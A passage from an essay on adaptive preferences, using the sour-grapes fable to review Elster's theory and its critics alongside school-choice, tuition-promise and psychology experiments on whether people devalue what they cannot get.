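A beats D and D beats E, so A also beats E, which brings the total to six of 15 possible comparisons. Assuming weak truth-telling would give 14. The method can't show whether the pupil prefers A to C, even though she ranked A higher, because the two are never feasible together. It also can't compare F with any of the others, because F is never feasible. She may have left F out because she dislikes it or because she knew she couldn't get in.

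A pupil might not bother to think about an outcome with a 5 percent chance, so researchers can ignore the unlikely rows. Without the last row, only four comparisons remain. Che and colleagues use the data to decide how many rows to keep. They start by trusting the lists completely, then use fewer and fewer rows until the estimates no longer conflict with those from each pupil's most likely row alone.

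They applied this to 3,731 pupils on Staten Island, a fairly self-contained part of New York, who applied to 50 programmes for the 2016–17 school year. Pupils could list 12 programmes, but only about 3 percent listed that many, so a lack of space can't explain many omissions. The team divided the pupils into eight groups by sex, ethnicity and whether they qualified for subsidised school lunches. The assumption that pupils list programmes truthfully failed the test in all eight groups. The team could use outcomes covering 70 to 100 percent of the probability in the four better-off groups, but only 20 to 50 percent in the four groups with subsidised lunches, so poorer pupils' lists are apparently a worse guide to what they want.

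The correction roughly doubles the predicted effect of admissions reforms on Staten Island, but the effect is still small. Black and Hispanic pupils there went to programmes where, on average, 57 percent of pupils were Black or Hispanic, compared with 31 percent for everyone else, a gap of 26 percentage points. The city had considered ending admission by academic record and home address. An analyst who took the lists at face value would predict that these reforms would narrow the gap by about one point. Using the corrected estimates, the analyst would predict about two.

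Che and colleagues suspect that housing is a large part of the reason, since the island's neighbourhoods are segregated and minority pupils appear less willing to travel. White and Asian boys from better-off families would go 0.45 miles further for a programme with 10 percentage points more high achievers in maths, while Black and Hispanic boys from poorer families would go only 0.10 miles further. The second group may care just as much about good schools but find a mile harder to travel, for example because their parents have no car. Each figure is a ratio of what pupils would gain from the school to the burden of the journey, so we can't tell from it which of the two differs between the groups.

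A more basic difficulty is that pupils act on the chances they think they have, which may differ from the real chances the computer calculates. Ignoring unlikely outcomes doesn't help when a pupil misjudges a likely one.

### Asking families what they thought their chances were

Beliefs matter even more where the admission system penalises honesty. Under *immediate acceptance*, an older alternative to deferred acceptance, the places given in each round are final. If Ana, Ben and Cleo list their true preferences, North takes Ana and South takes Cleo in the first round. South is full by the time Ben applies, so he ends up at East. He would have got into South if he had listed it first. Families therefore have to guess their chances of admission when deciding which school to list first.

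Suppose a family values a place at North at 10, one at South at 6 and one at East at nothing. If it lists South first, it is certain to get in. If it lists North first and is rejected, South will be full and it will get East. Listing North first is therefore worthwhile only if the family thinks its chance there is above 0.6. Its real chance is 0.8, but it believes the chance is 0.5, so it lists South first. A researcher who assumed that the family knew the real odds would conclude that it values North at no more than 6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5. Using the family's own belief raises that limit to 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12, which is consistent with the true value of 10.

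In *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms* (2020), Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman collected data on the beliefs needed for this correction by surveying families choosing schools in New Haven, Connecticut. Their earlier paper, *School Choice and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (2016), described the city's system as one that rewarded parents for accurate beliefs and careful strategising. Families' estimates of their chances of admission differed from their actual chances, and these estimates helped predict which schools they chose. The researchers then estimated preferences with a model in which families act on their own beliefs, including mistaken ones.

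After accounting for families' mistakes about their chances, the researchers found that families would be better off if the city switched to deferred acceptance. An analyst who assumed that families knew their chances would have reached the opposite conclusion. A plausible explanation is that a betting system lets families take the biggest risks for the schools they want most, which helps only if they can judge the risks. However, the survey covers a single city and relies on what families said they believed.

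### Promising students what most could already have had

American students apply to each college separately, so researchers usually have only a list of each college's applicants, not students' rankings of colleges. For state residents with family incomes below 30,000 dollars, a year at the University of Michigan's Ann Arbor campus cost 3,249 dollars on average after grants, compared with 12,316 dollars at the much less selective Eastern Michigan University nearby. Yet most high-achieving students from poor families never applied to Ann Arbor. An observer could easily have concluded that they didn't want to go.

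In *Closing the Gap*, Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues (2021) tested this with an experiment. Working with the university, they identified 3,910 students in two successive final-year classes who had good marks and test scores and qualified for subsidised school meals. They assigned whole high schools at random, so that eligible students at the same school got the same treatment. In September 2015 and 2016, the university sent students at half the schools a large, brightly coloured packet. In it, the university praised their work, urged them to apply and promised four years of free tuition if they got in, with no financial aid forms to fill in. The university also wrote to their parents and head teachers. Students at the other schools got the university's usual brochures.

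| | Usual brochures | Promise of free tuition |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to the University of Michigan | 26% | 68% |
| Enrolled at a highly selective college | 12% | 27% |

The whole rise in enrolment came from students going to Michigan. About a quarter of the extra students would not otherwise have gone to college, and the rest would have gone to less selective colleges.

Without the packet, 74 percent of these students would not have applied. If the packet discouraged nobody, it persuaded 42 out of every 74 of them, or 57 percent, to apply. So for most of them, the reason for not applying wasn't a settled lack of interest. However, some people will apply for anything that is free, so the 15-point rise in enrolment is better evidence of a strong wish to attend. It understates how many students wanted to go, because the university turned some of them down.

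The packet is an unusual and favourable setting because it changed what students could expect far more than what they would pay. The university already met poor students' financial need in full, and those who enrolled with and without the promise received almost identical aid. The promise could still affect who applied. Suppose a student gives herself a 50 percent chance of admission and a 30 percent chance of enough aid if she gets in, so her p is 0.15. If applying costs her 2, she will apply only if v is above about 13. The promise raises her p to 0.5, so she will apply if v is above 4.

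Doubt about money is only one explanation, though. Every student in the treated group got a packet that offered certainty, removed paperwork and gave encouragement, so the study can't separate the effects of the three. Dynarski and colleagues did not test separate versions because they had expected effects too small to tell apart. A lower price is an unlikely explanation, since the students' aid was so similar, although that comparison is imperfect because the packet changed who enrolled. The packet may also have convinced students that they were good enough for a selective college, but in that case we might expect more of them to have gone to other selective colleges too, and they didn't.

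*The Power of Certainty*, a later paper by Burland, Dynarski and colleagues, compared an unconditional promise of free tuition with an offer that depended on proof of financial need. The unconditional promise again raised applications and enrolment substantially. The conditional offer had a much smaller effect on applications and none on enrolment, so encouragement to apply is unlikely to be enough alone. But students with the conditional offer faced both a form and the possibility of not qualifying, so the experiment still doesn't separate the effect of paperwork from the effect of uncertainty.

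There is some evidence that uncertainty mattered more. According to The Hechinger Report, nearly all the students with the unconditional promise filled in the federal aid forms anyway, and they did so sooner than students without it. So they were able to complete the forms, though filling in a form may feel easier once free tuition no longer depends on it. The article also reports that some low-income families own homes that have risen in value and would get more aid from the unconditional promise than from the normal rules, so the promise did make the university cheaper for them.

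In July 2026 the researchers published a long-run follow-up, *Degrees of Mobility* (Burland, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), which reports that the promise made students 21 percentage points more likely to enrol at one of the University of Michigan's campuses. The university credits the promise with raising degree attainment and lifetime earnings, though the earnings figure must be largely a projection, since the first of these students started college only ten years ago. If more of them did finish degrees, they can't simply have been swayed by a glossy packet into something they didn't want.

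Of the students who received the promise, 32 percent still didn't apply. Some probably never read it. Only about 40 percent of the students visited the personal web page it advertised, though others may have read the letter without visiting the page. Some may have expected the university to reject them, since the promise didn't guarantee admission, and some may have preferred to stay near home. Others may once have hoped to go to a university like Michigan and given up the idea years before the packet arrived.

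## How an option's being out of reach can change the wish

Lowering the vine works as a test only if v stays the same while p goes up, but a low p can itself bring v down. A fox that stopped wanting grapes after years of being unable to reach them will walk past a low vine, just as a fox that never wanted them would. Similarly, a student who gave up on a selective university years ago may not apply even when offered free tuition, because she no longer wants to go.

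Jon Elster calls this process *adaptive preference formation*. He set out the theory in a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), edited by Sen and Williams, and later published a slightly different version in his own book. In his account, wanting many things one can't have is hard to live with, and something like a drive relieves the tension by reducing people's wants to fit the available options. People don't choose this and usually don't notice it. Elster expects the process to go too far, leaving people wanting less than they could get.

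### Other ways for wants to match what is available

Many people want roughly what they can have without having adapted in this sense. Elster distinguishes adaptation from several processes that look similar to an observer.

Learning can also change a preference. A farm labourer is reluctant to move to the city, moves anyway, and after a while prefers it. He may have found out what city life is like, or he may have got used to the place where he is stuck. To tell which, Elster suggests looking at what he prefers after going back to the countryside. If he learned something, he should still prefer the city, but if he adapted, his old preference for the countryside should return. Elster admits that this test isn't foolproof, because an addiction can also outlast the move, and the labourer might learn something new about farming when he gets home.

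In *precommitment*, an agent restricts its own options because of what it already wants. For example, some people marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. In adaptation, by contrast, the restriction produces the want. Precommitment can turn into adaptation, since a couple who married to protect their love may eventually love each other only because leaving is so difficult.

Elster follows the historian Paul Veyne in thinking that subjects who glorify their rulers are mostly led to it by their own need to escape constant frustration, which would be unbearable, rather than by somebody else's manipulation. The subjects look manipulated, and the rulers certainly benefit, but that benefit doesn't explain how the glorification came about.

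Adaptation is hardest to distinguish from deliberate self-shaping, which Elster calls *character planning* and associates with the Stoics and Buddhists. A person notices that she is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to want something else. Elster thinks she will usually do this by finding more to like in what she has, while people who adapt tend to belittle what they can't have. For example, a man in a mediocre marriage can learn to appreciate his wife's good points or dwell on the defects of the women who turned him down.

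Self-shaping and adaptation both change preferences in response to limited options. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three reasons in Elster for treating only adaptation as suspect, and rejects them all. The first is that adaptation is a purely causal process, but self-shaping has causes too. The second is that adaptation is unconscious, but so is the way most people come to want food or sleep. The third is that drives shape adapted preferences, while higher-order preferences (preferences about what to prefer) guide self-shaping. Colburn responds with Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who wants to have only obedient desires and so unconsciously suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. A higher-order preference is shaping her wants, but she hardly seems more autonomous for it.

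Colburn's own answer is that adaptation depends on *covert influence*, an explanation that the agent cannot be aware of. A woman who takes up hiking because her new village has no theatre can know this and still enjoy her walks. It is harder to imagine a fox who goes on scorning grapes while knowing that he scorns them only because he can't reach them. If Colburn is right, we can easily test whether the fox's dislike is adaptive by telling him where it came from, although he may not accept the explanation.

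In *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), Bovens argued that character planning leaves an agent with coherent preferences and sour grapes doesn't. As Colburn explains the idea, the fox lowers his opinion of one bunch without rethinking what he likes about grapes in general, so he should still eat an identical bunch that hangs lower. Colburn objects that this leaves out some kinds of adaptation, and a fox who no longer likes any grapes does seem to be an example.

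### Tests for whether a preference is free or adapted

Elster has no full definition of a free, or autonomous, preference, but he offers some partial tests. The simplest is freedom to do otherwise. If an agent wants to do something, is free both to do it and not to do it, and knows all this, then necessity can't have shaped the want.

The fox under the high vine fails this test because he can only go without grapes. A fox under the same vine who has always disliked grapes fails it too, so failing is only a reason for suspicion. The test has a worse problem if the vine comes down and the fox still walks past. He passes, because he can now eat or not eat and knows it, yet his indifference may have formed during the years when he had no choice. So the test can't rule out a habit left by a constraint that no longer holds.

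Elster also suggests looking at what else the agent wants. Someone who longs for many things she can't have probably doesn't adapt much in general. If the fox scorns the grapes but pines for hens behind a wire fence, that is slight evidence that his scorn is genuine.

Elster's third test compares preferences under two sets of options. Write x P₁ y if the agent strictly prefers x to y when the first set is available, and x P₂ y if it does so when the second is. Elster's condition for autonomy is that there should be no pair of options for which

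x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

A preference may become indifference, and indifference may become a preference, but a preference must not reverse. A fox who preferred raspberries to strawberries should not start preferring strawberries just because he has given up on grapes. In another example, a free man would rather be a free civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once he is in the camp, he would rather be a guard than a free civilian, and being a prisoner comes last. He has reversed his ranking of guard relative to both civilian and prisoner.

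If the fox's v falls from 10 to 0, he has become indifferent to the grapes and passes Elster's condition, but if it falls to −3, he would now rather go hungry than eat them, and he fails. Elster proposes the condition tentatively, and it does pass a fox whom a blind drive has brought to exactly 0. It would also wrongly fail a fox who has discovered that the grapes are mouldy, because he has a good reason to change his mind. So the tester needs to know what the fox wanted beforehand and that his beliefs about the grapes haven't changed.

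### What happens when the option returns

When an adapted agent's options improve, Elster expects either readaptation or release. A readapted fox eats the grapes he can now reach and considers them the best food in the wood. A released fox eats them too, but starts wanting things still out of reach, such as the hens. Someone who saw only that both foxes ate the grapes couldn't tell them apart.

On Elster's theory, a favourable setting ought to bring the wish back, but the people he describes reverse their preferences after extended exposure to a new way of life. A conductor who reserves a choir place for one week, or a university that sends one letter, may not give an adapted wish enough time to recover. Keeping the option within reach for years would be a fairer test.

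Release may also make people less content. *The American Soldier*, a study published in 1949, found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that frequent promotions had raised excessive hopes. Elster suggests that soldiers who saw real chances may also have stopped suppressing their ambitions. Asking frustrated soldiers to estimate their chances would help distinguish the two explanations, because the estimates should be too high if Merton is right but could be accurate if Elster is.

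Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), thinks that in many of Elster's examples the wish never went away. The fox works up disgust for the grapes and thinks about their defects whenever they come to mind, but he still wants them. As soon as he can have them, he drops the disgust and admits he wants them. Breakey contrasts this with what he calls *Hellenistic adaptation*, after the Stoics and Epicureans, in which an agent finds that a desire brings only frustration and loses the desire. The distinction helps to explain why only some wishes come back at once.

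Breakey describes a further condition, resignation, that could mislead any observer who relies on behaviour. Someone who has learned that nothing she does makes a difference, or that her happiness doesn't matter, may still want something badly and do nothing about it. A resigned fox with v = 10 might lie under a vine at nose height and not lift his head. The rule for when an agent tries doesn't apply to him, because his wishes no longer guide what he does. An observer might learn more by asking him than by watching him, provided he thinks his answer is worth giving.

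### Three foxes under a lower vine

Bovens describes three foxes who can't reach the grapes: one changes its taste, one its belief and one its frame. The three should behave differently from one another if somebody lowers the vine, though Bovens doesn't discuss that case.

| Fox | What has changed | The same grapes, within reach | Other grapes, plainly ripe and within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane's | Taste | Leaves them | Leaves them |
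| Phaedrus's | Belief | Leaves them until he has evidence that they are ripe | Eats them |
| La Fontaine's | Frame | Probably eats them when he is hungry and alone | Probably eats them too |

The second bunch therefore distinguishes Crane's fox from Phaedrus's. Waiting might also tell them apart, because Phaedrus's fox says the grapes aren't ripe *yet*, so it should come back in a few weeks.

La Fontaine's fox is the least predictable. He may well eat grapes once he can reach them, just as the smoker outside the closed shop may well buy a packet when it opens. But if he has come to see grapes as food for low-lives, he could avoid even a low vine when other foxes are present. The tester would have to try him both in company and alone.

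These predictions assume that the change lasts after its cause is gone. Phaedrus's fox came to believe the grapes were unripe because the belief eased his frustration. Once the grapes are within reach, he is no longer frustrated, and he may decide they are ripe without any new evidence. So a fox who returns as soon as he can reach the grapes could have changed his belief or his frame, or could have been pretending from the start.

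Pretending to have a preference can also produce it. Bovens gives the example of someone who dislikes dry white wine but joins friends for tastings and acts as if he enjoys it, expecting that he eventually will. Similarly, a fox who only says that the grapes are sour may lose his wish for them if he keeps up the act for long enough, so testing him after a year could give a different result from testing him the next morning.

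### Should adapted wants count?

Elster's main interest was ethical. Utilitarianism judges policies by the welfare they produce, and many versions of it measure welfare by how far people get what they want. By that measure, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't harm him, since he doesn't want them. But he is indifferent to them only because he thinks he can't have them, so his indifference is a poor justification for withholding them.

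Elster develops the objection by asking whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain was a good thing. He supposes that it made people materially better off but raised their wants even faster. The satisfaction scores below are invented.

| | Village | Factory town | Richer factory town |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the old wants | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| With the new wants | 3 | 6 | 9 |

People start in the village with their old wants and a satisfaction score of 8. Industrialisation takes them to the factory town and gives them new wants. Their score falls to 6 because they can now imagine the richer town and want to live there. But they wouldn't go back, since with their new wants the village would score only 3.

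A utilitarian who uses only people's rankings can't give advice, because the old wants favour the village, the new ones favour the town, and the rankings give no basis for choosing between them. A utilitarian who adds up amounts of satisfaction would conclude that everyone should have stayed in the village, because 8 is more than 6. Elster finds this unacceptable. He thinks that gaining wants of one's own can be worth some loss of contentment, and that handing out tranquillisers wouldn't solve social problems.

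Elster concedes a gap in the argument. If the new frustration came from unrealistic hopes rather than from higher aspirations, a utilitarian could dismiss it as irrational, and Elster isn't confident of his replies to this. A utilitarian could also accept that people who were happy in the village really were better off there. Elster does seem right that two people can report the same satisfaction, one because she has what she always wanted and the other because she gave up, and that we can't tell them apart by measuring satisfaction. He concludes that ethics should take into account the history of people's wants.

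### In defence of adapting

The philosopher Donald Bruckner thinks that many adaptive preferences are rational. As Breakey reports his view, an adaptive preference is rational if the agent would endorse it on examining it. She must be able to keep it autonomously, but she needn't have acquired it that way. Breakey supports this with the case of Amy, whose parents forced her to play tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune. She is now free of them and loves the game. Ignoring her wish to play because it began in coercion would not help her.

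Like Holton, Bruckner distinguishes a change of taste from a false belief about quality. In his view, the fable's fox is irrational only because he decides without evidence that the grapes are sour. A fox who merely stops wanting grapes spares himself much frustration. The fable makes adaptation look foolish in large part because it mixes up the two.

The separation is useful, but the test of endorsement is less reliable. Friedman's obedient wife might examine her willingness to wash the dishes and endorse it wholeheartedly, because her upbringing shaped the standards she judges it by. Requiring her to reflect with full knowledge of every alternative would avoid this problem, but then hardly anyone's preferences would pass the test.

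### What deprived people want

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2001), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum is more suspicious of adapted wants. She tells the story of Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti seems to have thought that abuse was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. She later left, developed firm views about her bodily integrity, and began helping other battered women report their cases to the police. Nussbaum concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She would start instead from a list of central human capabilities, the things people should be able to do and be. She doesn't object to all adaptation, since she accepts that people are better off for having given up a childhood wish to fly.

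Vasanti's preferences may not have changed much. She already found the abuse painful and bad, so she presumably would have preferred a life without it. But she lacked the idea that she had rights and that her husband was violating them. In the terms used for the fox, this looks more like a low p than a low v.

Baber, in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), makes a similar objection to Nussbaum's account of women who put up with bad conditions until they took part in a consciousness-raising programme. They then protested to the local government, demanding clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum says the programme challenged their entrenched preferences. Baber thinks they had preferred better conditions all along and needed information about what they could get. Their behaviour fits both accounts. Asking the women before the programme whether they would like clean water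 if somebody provided it could have helped to decide between the two accounts.

According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Serene Khader thinks the problem with adaptive preferences is that they don't lead to flourishing lives. She rejects the idea that deprived people lack autonomy. She sees oppressed people as agents who choose reasonably from the few options they have, and she wants outsiders not to blame their cultures for those limits. Her view still allows outsiders to intervene, but it gives them no reason to treat the people they help as unable to judge for themselves.

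Khader's classification of adaptive preferences includes forced trade-offs. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs*, a thesis that argues against including them, describes a mother who can't feed her daughter and realises that the girl will survive only if she marries a man with money. We can't infer from the mother's decision whether she favours such marriages. If someone gave the family enough to eat and she then kept her daughter at home, we would have good evidence that her preferences had never adapted. The thesis seems right about this case, and the mistake it warns against is serious for anyone designing aid, because someone who thinks the mother's values are the problem will offer her education when she needs food.

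### Telling a lost wish from one that never existed

If an agent still refuses an option when success is certain and trying takes little effort, and it knows what it is refusing, it may be resigned. If it isn't resigned, it probably doesn't want the option now. It may have adapted, or it may never have been interested. Either could be true of the madrassa students in Pakistan who turned down a hypothetical free place at a Western-style university.

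The best evidence that a wish has adapted is a record from before the option closed. A teenager's old diary might show that she dreamed of medical school until her father lost his job. A wish that faded soon after an option closed is also more likely to have adapted than one that faded years before it closed. Elster suggests also checking whether a person's preferences have repeatedly shifted with her options. He considers this a crude guide, since people may adapt at some times in their lives and not at others.

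Without a record of what the agent used to want, a tester can let the agent live with the option. If grapes hang at nose height all season, a fox who has adapted should gradually regain his taste for them, while a fox with a settled dislike should not. But a fox who had never eaten grapes might also come to like them, and that wish would be new. Raising the vine again may then show whether the liking depends on having grapes within reach. On Elster's account, a liking that came from learning should survive, while one that follows what is available should fade. Neither result would show what the fox wanted before the season began.

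Some options have been closed to a person since birth, so an observer can't look for a wish from before they closed. A girl who grows up where no woman has ever been a doctor may never want to be one, or write about it in her diaries. An observer could instead compare her with similar girls who grew up where women did practise medicine. If many more of those girls want to be doctors, growing up without that option probably explains part of the difference. But the comparison can't show whether this particular girl would have wanted to be a doctor if she had grown up there.

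## Experiments on whether people devalue what they cannot get

A person's history rarely shows whether she wants something less because she can't have it. Experimenters can test this by making the same thing seem attainable to some randomly chosen people and unattainable to the rest. With enough people, both groups should want it equally at first, so a clear difference afterwards must come from how good their chances looked.

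### Failing a practice test

The psychologist Hallgeir Sjåstad and his colleagues Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent used this method to test whether failure makes a later success look better or worse. Pedersen (2020), in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, summarises their six experiments, which had 1,304 participants in Norway and the United States. In five of them, people took a practice round of a cognitive test and got good or bad feedback at random. In the other, the feedback was about their academic performance.

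*Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, the research team's own article in Scientific American, describes the procedure. The researchers told half the participants that they were in the bottom 20 percent and the other half that they were in the top 20 percent. Everyone then predicted, from 0 to 10, how happy they would be to place in the top 10 percent on the real test. People who were told they had done badly predicted less happiness. But when the researchers gave everybody a top score, the two groups were equally happy, and those who had been told they did badly were much happier than they had expected. This is unusual, because people generally overestimate how strongly a future event will affect their feelings.

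Until they got the top score, people with poor feedback also claimed that their performance had no bearing on who they were or how well they would do in life. The researchers' analysis suggests that this denial helps explain the low predictions. If so, the low predictions were a way of protecting self-esteem. This explanation is less certain than the main result because the researchers randomly assigned the feedback but not the denial.

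People with a strong motivation to achieve didn't react like this. *Why do we give up so easily?* (Folkestad, 2017) reports that even after a resounding failure, they still expected a top score to delight them, and they were right.

The team has replicated its main result. *Future-oriented thinking* (2017), from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), describes an early version of the work with five experiments and 690 participants. If those five stayed the same, the sixth had about 600 participants. The sixth experiment showed the same effect on predicted pride and gratitude. Two of the six experiments were replications that the team registered in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

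### What the top score can show

The top score is an extreme case of a favourable setting, because it leaves the prize unchanged and makes getting it certain. If the poor feedback had destroyed people's interest in doing well, we would expect the top score to please them less. It didn't, so the feedback apparently lowered their estimate of how much they would enjoy success. These people resemble Phaedrus's fox, who is wrong about the grapes, more than Crane's fox, who has lost his taste for them.

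Underestimating what something is worth can stop someone from trying to get it. Suppose passing an exam is worth v = 8 to a student, but after failing a mock exam she expects it to be worth only 5. Preparing for the real one takes effort equivalent to c = 2, and she puts her chance of passing at 0.3. With the right estimate, she would expect to gain 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 and would prepare. With her own estimate, she expects 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so she doesn't. If a tutor raised her chance to 0.5, she would expect 2.5 and would prepare despite her low estimate. A high enough chance of success can therefore lead people to pursue something they undervalue, unless they value it at less than the effort of trying.

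However, participants could have been equally happy at the end even if some had wanted a top score less. A top score surprises people who expected to do badly, and the pleasure of the surprise may have made up for a weaker wish. The score also removed any need for self-protection, so a wish that had really faded could have come back at that moment. Participants didn't have to decide whether to try for a top score, so the results don't show how many would have given up. A practice test also can't show what happens to a wish that has been out of reach for years, which is the case that concerns Elster most.

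### When an outcome merely looks unlikely

Failure lowers people's chances, but it also hurts. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, studied the effect of low chances without any failure. In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, they surveyed 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university campus in California. Each questionnaire quoted an invented expert forecast. The five versions ranged from a 51–43 win for Al Gore, through a 47–47 tie, to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's victory would be for them, from 1 to 9.

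Republicans rated a Bush victory as more desirable when it seemed more likely, and they did the same for a Gore victory. Democrats' ratings of a Gore victory also rose with his chances, but their ratings of a Bush victory rose only weakly with his. So partisans tended to devalue a victory they wanted when it looked unlikely, and to view one they didn't want more favourably when it looked likely. Psychologists call the second reaction a "sweet lemon". The ratings of people who supported neither party showed no clear trend.

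People can also learn from a forecast of votes what everybody else thinks, so partisans may have followed the crowd. That seems unlikely, because people with no party should have been the easiest to sway. Kay and colleagues avoided this problem in a second study by asking 203 Stanford students about tuition fees. Each student read that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of a very large or very small rise or cut, and rated how desirable it would be. Students thought less of a large cut when it was less likely, and minded a large rise less when it was more likely. Their ratings of small changes didn't depend on how likely the changes were.

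Students always rated cuts above rises, so their preferences shifted without reversing. Those preferences would therefore meet Elster's condition for a free preference, even though the odds had influenced them. The shift might have been larger if the students had believed the stated odds. Kay and colleagues asked a separate group how likely the changes seemed, and the answers averaged 4.3, 4.6 and 6.0 on a nine-point scale for stated chances of 20, 50 and 80 percent.

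The results of the tuition study could also be explained without self-deception. Students could reason that if the trustees think a large rise is likely, the university probably needs the money. If the trustees think a large cut is unlikely, the university probably can't afford one, and teaching might suffer if it happened. Students could also expect small changes to affect teaching very little. These beliefs would produce the same pattern of ratings. Asking students what each change would do to the university would have helped to test this explanation.

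Lottery odds don't carry this kind of information about the prize. Kay and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment by Tom Pyszczynski in which people who thought they had a relatively good chance of winning found the prize more attractive than people who thought their chance was poor. This happened only when the prize was large. The experiment is therefore better evidence that low odds alone can make something less appealing, if people care about it.

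### How ratings can spread apart when no preference has changed

Walking away from the grapes may also make the fox think less of them. Psychologists have studied this effect with the *free-choice experiment*, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate several items, choose between items they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. On average, ratings rise for the chosen items and fall for the rejected ones. The usual explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their actions and opinions clash, which they relieve by changing their opinions.

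Chen and Risen showed that the ratings can spread apart in this way even if nobody's preferences change. Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues explain in *Sour grapes and sweet victories* (2019) that ratings are noisy, so two items can get the same rating by chance when a person really prefers one of them. Her choice then tends to reveal the preference the first ratings missed.

Suppose snack A is worth 6 to Ann and snack B is worth 4. Each time she rates the snacks or chooses between them, she relies on a new impression of each one's value, which is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low.

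1. A looks like a 5 or a 7 to her, and B looks like a 3 or a 5. One time in four, she rates both at 5. The researcher wants a close choice, so he uses only these cases.
2. Ann chooses. With fresh impressions, A looks better to her unless both look like a 5, when she tosses a coin. She therefore picks A seven times in eight.
3. She rates both again. Her new ratings average 6 for A and 4 for B, whichever she chose.

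The chosen snack is now 2 points ahead on average if Ann picked A, and 2 points behind if she picked B. Its average lead across all trials is 7/8 × 2 − 1/8 × 2 = 1.5 points. The snacks' ratings were equal at the start, so it looks to the researcher as if choosing changed Ann's mind, but she valued the snacks at 6 and 4 throughout.

To fix this, Chen and Risen added a control group that rates everything twice before choosing. In that group, Ann's second ratings would still average 6 and 4, and she would still pick A seven times in eight. The researcher would again find a lead of 1.5 for the chosen snack, which her choice can't have caused because she hadn't made it yet. Only a larger lead in the ordinary experiment is evidence that choosing changes preferences. If the lead there were 1.9, for example, choosing would account for 0.4 of it.

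When Chen and Risen ran the control, ratings spread apart there too. Vinckier and colleagues report that the first comparisons between the two orders gave mixed results, but that several later studies found an effect of choosing on top of the statistical one. Not all of those later studies were conclusive. In other experiments, researchers attributed choices to participants who hadn't made them, and the ratings still spread apart. Such choices can't reveal a hidden preference, so this is good evidence of a real effect. The effect is more reliable when people remember what they chose.

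The experiments with practice tests avoid Chen and Risen's problem because the feedback is random and so unrelated to participants' tastes. Most observers don't have random feedback. If a man calls a job attractive, turns it down and then calls it dull, he may have persuaded himself that it was dull, or he may have overrated it at first.

### Squeezing a handle for snacks

In the fable, the fox decides to jump, makes an effort and fails, and any of these might change how he feels about grapes. Vinckier and colleagues separated these effects in three experiments with 18, 24 and 24 hungry participants. People rated 120 or 150 foods. They could then try to earn 90 of these foods by squeezing a handgrip hard enough for a few seconds, though some of the targets were beyond their strength. They rated the foods again, did another round of squeezing and rated the foods a final time. They ate nothing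 between ratings, so they could not learn how the foods tasted.

Ratings went up for foods that people had tried to earn and down for those they had declined. Among the foods they had tried for, ratings were higher after success than after failure. How hard they had squeezed made no clear difference, so the experiment doesn't support the common idea that people value things more after working for them.

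To rule out the statistical illusion, the team compared a model in which values stay fixed and ratings vary by chance with models in which past actions change the ratings, the values themselves or both. Models in which past actions changed the values behind both later ratings and later decisions best described an estimated 49 percent of participants, more than any alternative. The team also tested its method on simulated people with fixed values, and the method did not produce false effects of this size.

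The table uses the model's average estimates of how each action changed the value of a food. The totals are simple sums.

| What the participant did | Effect of the decision | Effect of the outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried and succeeded | +1.8 | +0.7 | +2.5 |
| Tried and failed | +1.8 | −0.7 | +1.1 |
| Declined | −1.8 | none | −1.8 |

On these figures, a fox who jumps and misses ends up liking the grapes slightly more than before, though less than if he had reached them. Only a fox who never jumps ends up liking them less than before. We shouldn't expect the same numbers for a career or a marriage, but they suggest that an observer should distinguish people who failed from people who never tried.

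A participant who had failed to earn a food might also turn it down later because he thought he couldn't get it. This was possible in the first experiment, where each food kept the same target. In the other two, the researchers paired foods with new targets, so failing to earn a food once didn't indicate how hard it would be to earn the next time. The main effects appeared in those experiments as well, so lower expectations of getting the food can't easily explain them.

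### When failure makes success look better

According to theories of scarcity, people want things more when they become harder to get, and sellers exploit this by making products seem scarce. Theories of *reactance*, the urge to resist limits on one's freedom, make a similar prediction. Kay and colleagues tested their own prediction against these theories, and the partisans and students who cared about the outcome moved in the opposite direction from what the theories predicted.

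Both sides could be right about different situations. A shopper who sees the last three coats on a rail may take the empty hangers as a sign that the coats are good, and she still has a high chance of getting one. Missing out wouldn't reflect on her ability, so she has little reason to protect herself by disparaging the coats.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of current failures on predicted well-being for future success*, found some evidence that failure can raise the value people place on success. They gave 168 people a "fun quiz" with one part on estimating weights, such as a whale's, and another on estimating quantities, such as the number of leaves in a picture. They then told each person that they had done well on one part and badly on the other. People tended to expect more happiness from a future top score on the part they had done badly on.

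This doesn't necessarily mean that failing made success more valuable. Someone who already believes she is good at counting leaves gains little from hearing it again, but she would learn something new from a top score for guessing weights. The second experiment avoids this problem because each of its 407 participants got a single result. Hou and colleagues described the test to some people as fun and to others as a measure of intelligence that would predict their success in life. They then asked participants to rate, out of 10, how happy they would be to place in the top 10 percent on a new test.

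| Description of the test | Told they were in the top 15% | Told they were in the bottom 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Fun | 8.45 | 8.65 |
| Measure of intelligence | 9.50 | 8.42 |

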